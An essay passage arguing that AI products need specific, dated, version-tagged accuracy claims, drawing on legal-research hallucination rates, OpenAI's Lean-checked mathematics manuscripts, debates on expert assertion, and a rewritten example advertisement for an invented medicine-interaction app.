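Specific claims are easier to check, and some companies that sell AI for legal research made very specific ones. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes their statements from 2023. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its method avoided hallucinations. That method was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents, such as court decisions, and gives the results to the language model to use in its answer.

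The Stanford researchers ran what they describe as the first preregistered test of such tools. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. If the errors were independent, a lawyer who asked four questions would have a 53% chance of getting at least one hallucination at the lower rate and an 80% chance at the higher rate.

The companies could have honestly advertised "fewer invented answers than a general chatbot," because the same test found that their tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, then a leading general model. That claim would have given law firms a reason to buy, and lawyers would still have known to keep checking the answers.

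LexisNexis's guarantee covered citations, which may be a narrower promise than it sounds. A tool could cite only real cases and still describe them wrongly, much as OpenEvidence summarised real research that didn't apply to the patient. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement will probably not notice that the word "citations" limits the promise.

These rates date from May 2024. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the rates are a poor guide to how legal tools perform in December 2026 and may well be several times too high. But a law firm can't work out the current rate by guessing how much the technology has improved, and a rate measured on one version of a tool may not apply to the next. Any published error rate therefore needs a date and a version number.

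### Proofs that a computer can check

OpenAI offered unusually strong evidence for its claims on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on its faulty construction.

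About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no such code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a sign error of the kind that invalidated those three would normally stop a proof from passing. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result.

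With such a check, readers no longer have to trust the model, its maker or a confident tone, but they do have to know exactly what Lean has checked. Xena gives the example of a few lines of code that seem to express Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement in the code is that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as a properly written statement but will never accept a proof of it.

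A formal statement that is true but weaker than the advertised one is more likely to mislead people than a false one, because Lean will accept its proof. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem, but someone who read only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did, and would be wrong about 13% of the time.

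The work of checking a statement also varies. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the statement of a major result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition. In another company's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all, although the proof's success is strong evidence that the definitions are right.

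Running the check can be difficult too. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Whether the intended readers can check evidence depends on their equipment and training. For example, a patient can follow a link to a medicine's leaflet but can't rerun a clinical benchmark.

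In mid-November 2026, mathematicians had still not systematically checked the Lean statements against the papers, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures. The release is a good model for other fields mainly because it made this remaining work visible. OpenAI warned that results without Lean code might contain errors and that some results had been verified more thoroughly than others (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). That warning is far more useful than "AI can make mistakes" because it shows readers which papers need the most care.

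### Counting the failures

A list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. That rate is remarkable for open research problems but would be terrible for school homework, so readers can't interpret an error rate unless the maker names the task.

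OpenAI had been less forthcoming before. When it announced ten mathematical results in August, at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, an account of an earlier set of problems, acknowledges that some answers were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". That selection can make a system look much better than it is for someone who will ask only once. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 87%. The 87% figure describes the model together with a person who can recognise the right answer, which most customers can't do.

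In September 2026, an advisory group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The group asks AI companies to report how many comparable problems their models failed to solve, name the model, publish the prompts, and state clearly how much of each proof a computer has checked. It also asks them not to treat the release of results as marketing.

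OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on this advice for the October release, and the count of attempted problems suggests that it did. It followed the advice only partly, giving the prompts for just ten of the proofs. Still, the change since August suggests that a professional community can get a company to disclose its failures without a law requiring it, at least when the company wants that community's approval.

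OpenAI also handled the corrections fairly well. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says each withdrawn manuscript carried an explanation of its flaw. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. KPMG's report on AI agents, by comparison, stayed online for about eight months. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate of 3 in 722, because hardly anyone could have read the manuscripts carefully in a day. A single sign error led to all three withdrawals, which shows why a correction has to cover everything that depends on the original mistake.

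Not everyone was satisfied with this. The same news report describes an association of professional mathematicians that called the mass release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The association objected less to mistakes than to the large number of results that no human had understood.

### What "expert" claims beyond being right

That complaint raises the question of whether being right is enough to make a source an expert. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *Assertion and isolated second-hand knowledge* (2011) that experts may know something that they still should not state. Her main example, which *Knowledge and Assertion* examines critically, is an oncologist called Matilda. A competent and reliable colleague has correctly told her what cancer her patient Derek has, but nothing else. Matilda therefore knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she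 still shouldn't tell it to Derek as his doctor.

Lackey's reason is that expertise brings duties. Before giving a diagnosis, an oncologist may need to see the test results, have reasons for choosing this condition over another, and know the size and nature of the cancer. Derek is entitled to ask about all of this, but Matilda could only repeat what her colleague said.

Other philosophers disagree about what she lacks. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, think such cases require a kind of understanding, not just more or better knowledge. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject the argument. They say science depends on a division of labour, so experts inevitably and frequently state things they know only from others. A climate scientist who quotes a temperature record compiled by someone else has surely done nothing wrong.

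In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Lackey herself considers a much weaker standard, suggesting that it might be enough for an expert to offer true testimony reliably. Her example is a doctor who is too modest to believe her own diagnoses, but whose patients would still do well to listen to her.

The disagreement matters for AI because a maker that calls its system an "expert" doesn't say which standard it means. A reader may conclude that the system is usually right, that it can explain its answers, or that it has looked into the reader's own case. A medicine chatbot that copies an entry from a reliable database could meet the weak standard. It would also be in Matilda's position if it had never asked about the patient's kidneys and couldn't say why the drug combination was dangerous.

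AI systems can do more than repeat what they have read. GPT-6 Astra solved unpublished physics problems, and OpenAI's model proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The mathematics also shows that a result can be reliable before any person can explain it, since a proof that has passed Lean is about as certain as anything in science.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* sets out the traditional norm that people who publish a paper understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A company can now meet these conditions separately. Lean can do much of the verifying, and in August OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). Understanding may come only after mathematicians have worked through the papers.

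How much this matters depends on how people will use the answer. Bird and Hills seem right about facts that a user can apply directly, such as whether a medicine contains lactose, because a reliable source is enough for those. Lackey's standard fits advice better, because a patient needs the reasons behind advice to adapt it to circumstances the source may not have considered. The word "expert" does not distinguish between these cases, so a maker does better to drop it and state what it would have implied.

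"Scientific instrument" can be a more honest label for an AI system, provided that the company reports accuracy as instrument makers do. A thermometer, for example, might be specified as accurate to within 0.1°C between 35°C and 42°C. A company that calls its AI system an instrument should likewise publish how accurate the system is and on which tasks.

### What the description should contain

An honest description of an AI system must name the task the system is fit for and the nearby tasks it isn't fit for. People assume that a system that can answer hard questions can also answer easy ones, so they won't guess these limits on their own. Naming the task also prevents a company from testing the system on one task and advertising it for another.

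For an AI system, the equivalent of an engineering tolerance is a measured error rate, given with the number of cases tested, the system's version, the test date and the name of whoever ran the test. US law already requires advertisers to have evidence for such claims. An honest description also requires them to publish enough of that evidence for a customer or competitor to challenge the claim. If nobody has measured the error rate, advertisers should say so, because customers will otherwise guess it from the product's name.

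A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because errors differ in their consequences. Users of the email assistant that was wrong half the time minded missed meetings far more than false alarms. A description should therefore report the main kinds of error separately and identify those a user is unlikely to notice.

People also need to know who checks the answers. The company should say whether a pharmacist reviews each one or nobody does. Telling users to verify everything is honest only if they have a practical way to do it. The Lean code and a link to the relevant paragraph of a leaflet both give them one, but a list of 40 journal articles mostly doesn't.

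Someone also has to answer for harm. If Moran is right about assurance, a company that invites reliance in its advertisement but refuses responsibility in its terms of service misleads people about the most important part of the offer. It may reasonably limit its responsibility to the named task, as long as the limit is as easy to find as the advertisement.

Finally, the description should cover how the company will correct mistakes and notify the people who received them. Most chatbot users never learn that an answer was wrong, so a correction on a web page is unlikely to reach them. A company running an online service can often identify the accounts that received the wrong answer and write to their owners.

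### An advertisement, rewritten

Here is an advertisement for an invented product, of a kind that would be easy to find in any app store:

> **Meet PillWise, your expert AI pharmacist.** Trained on millions of medical papers, PillWise gives you answers you can trust, day or night. *PillWise can make mistakes.*

The description doesn't specify a task. "Trained on millions of medical papers" describes the training data but doesn't show how often the system's answers are right. "Answers you can trust" invites people to rely on the system, and the last line partly withdraws that invitation without identifying which answers to doubt. In California, calling the system a "pharmacist" might also be illegal.

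Suppose the company tests the product properly. An honest version could then read:

> PillWise tells adults whether two medicines are safe to take together. It covers the 1,200 medicines that pharmacies dispense most often, and should not be used for doses, for children or during pregnancy. In September 2026, pharmacists at an independent hospital tested version 4 on 2,000 pairs of medicines. It missed 12 of the 400 dangerous pairs and wrongly warned about 18 of the 1,600 safe ones. Most of the missed pairs included a medicine less than a year old. No pharmacist sees your answer before you do, so you should talk to your pharmacist before you start or stop a medicine. Each answer links to the paragraph of the official leaflet that supports it. If you use PillWise for its stated purpose and a wrong answer harms you, our company is responsible. You can report mistakes with the button under any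 answer. We investigate within two working days and write to everyone who received the same wrong answer.

The company could truthfully have advertised 98.5% accuracy, since PillWise got 30 of the 2,000 pairs wrong. But that figure combines a 1.1% error rate on safe pairs with a 3% error rate on dangerous ones, and patients care much more about errors on the dangerous pairs. A program that called every pair safe would score 80% on the same test and miss every dangerous pair. Because the test included only 400 dangerous pairs, of which PillWise missed 12, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%.

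Many people won't read the full description, and numbers may not fully correct the expectations of those who do, as with the email assistant's accuracy gauge. The company should therefore repeat the most important warning where it applies, for example by telling a patient who enters a new medicine that PillWise is more likely to miss interactions with it. The full description is still useful to pharmacists, journalists and regulators, who can test its claims on behalf of everyone else.

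The honest advertisement will probably also attract fewer customers than the original, and it gives critics a number to refute. Hospitals and insurers could reduce that disadvantage by refusing to buy products without such figures.

The figures also apply only to the version that was tested. If the company replaces the language model behind PillWise in January, the September results no longer describe the product, even though its name and advertisement are the same. The company then has to repeat the test or take the figures down.
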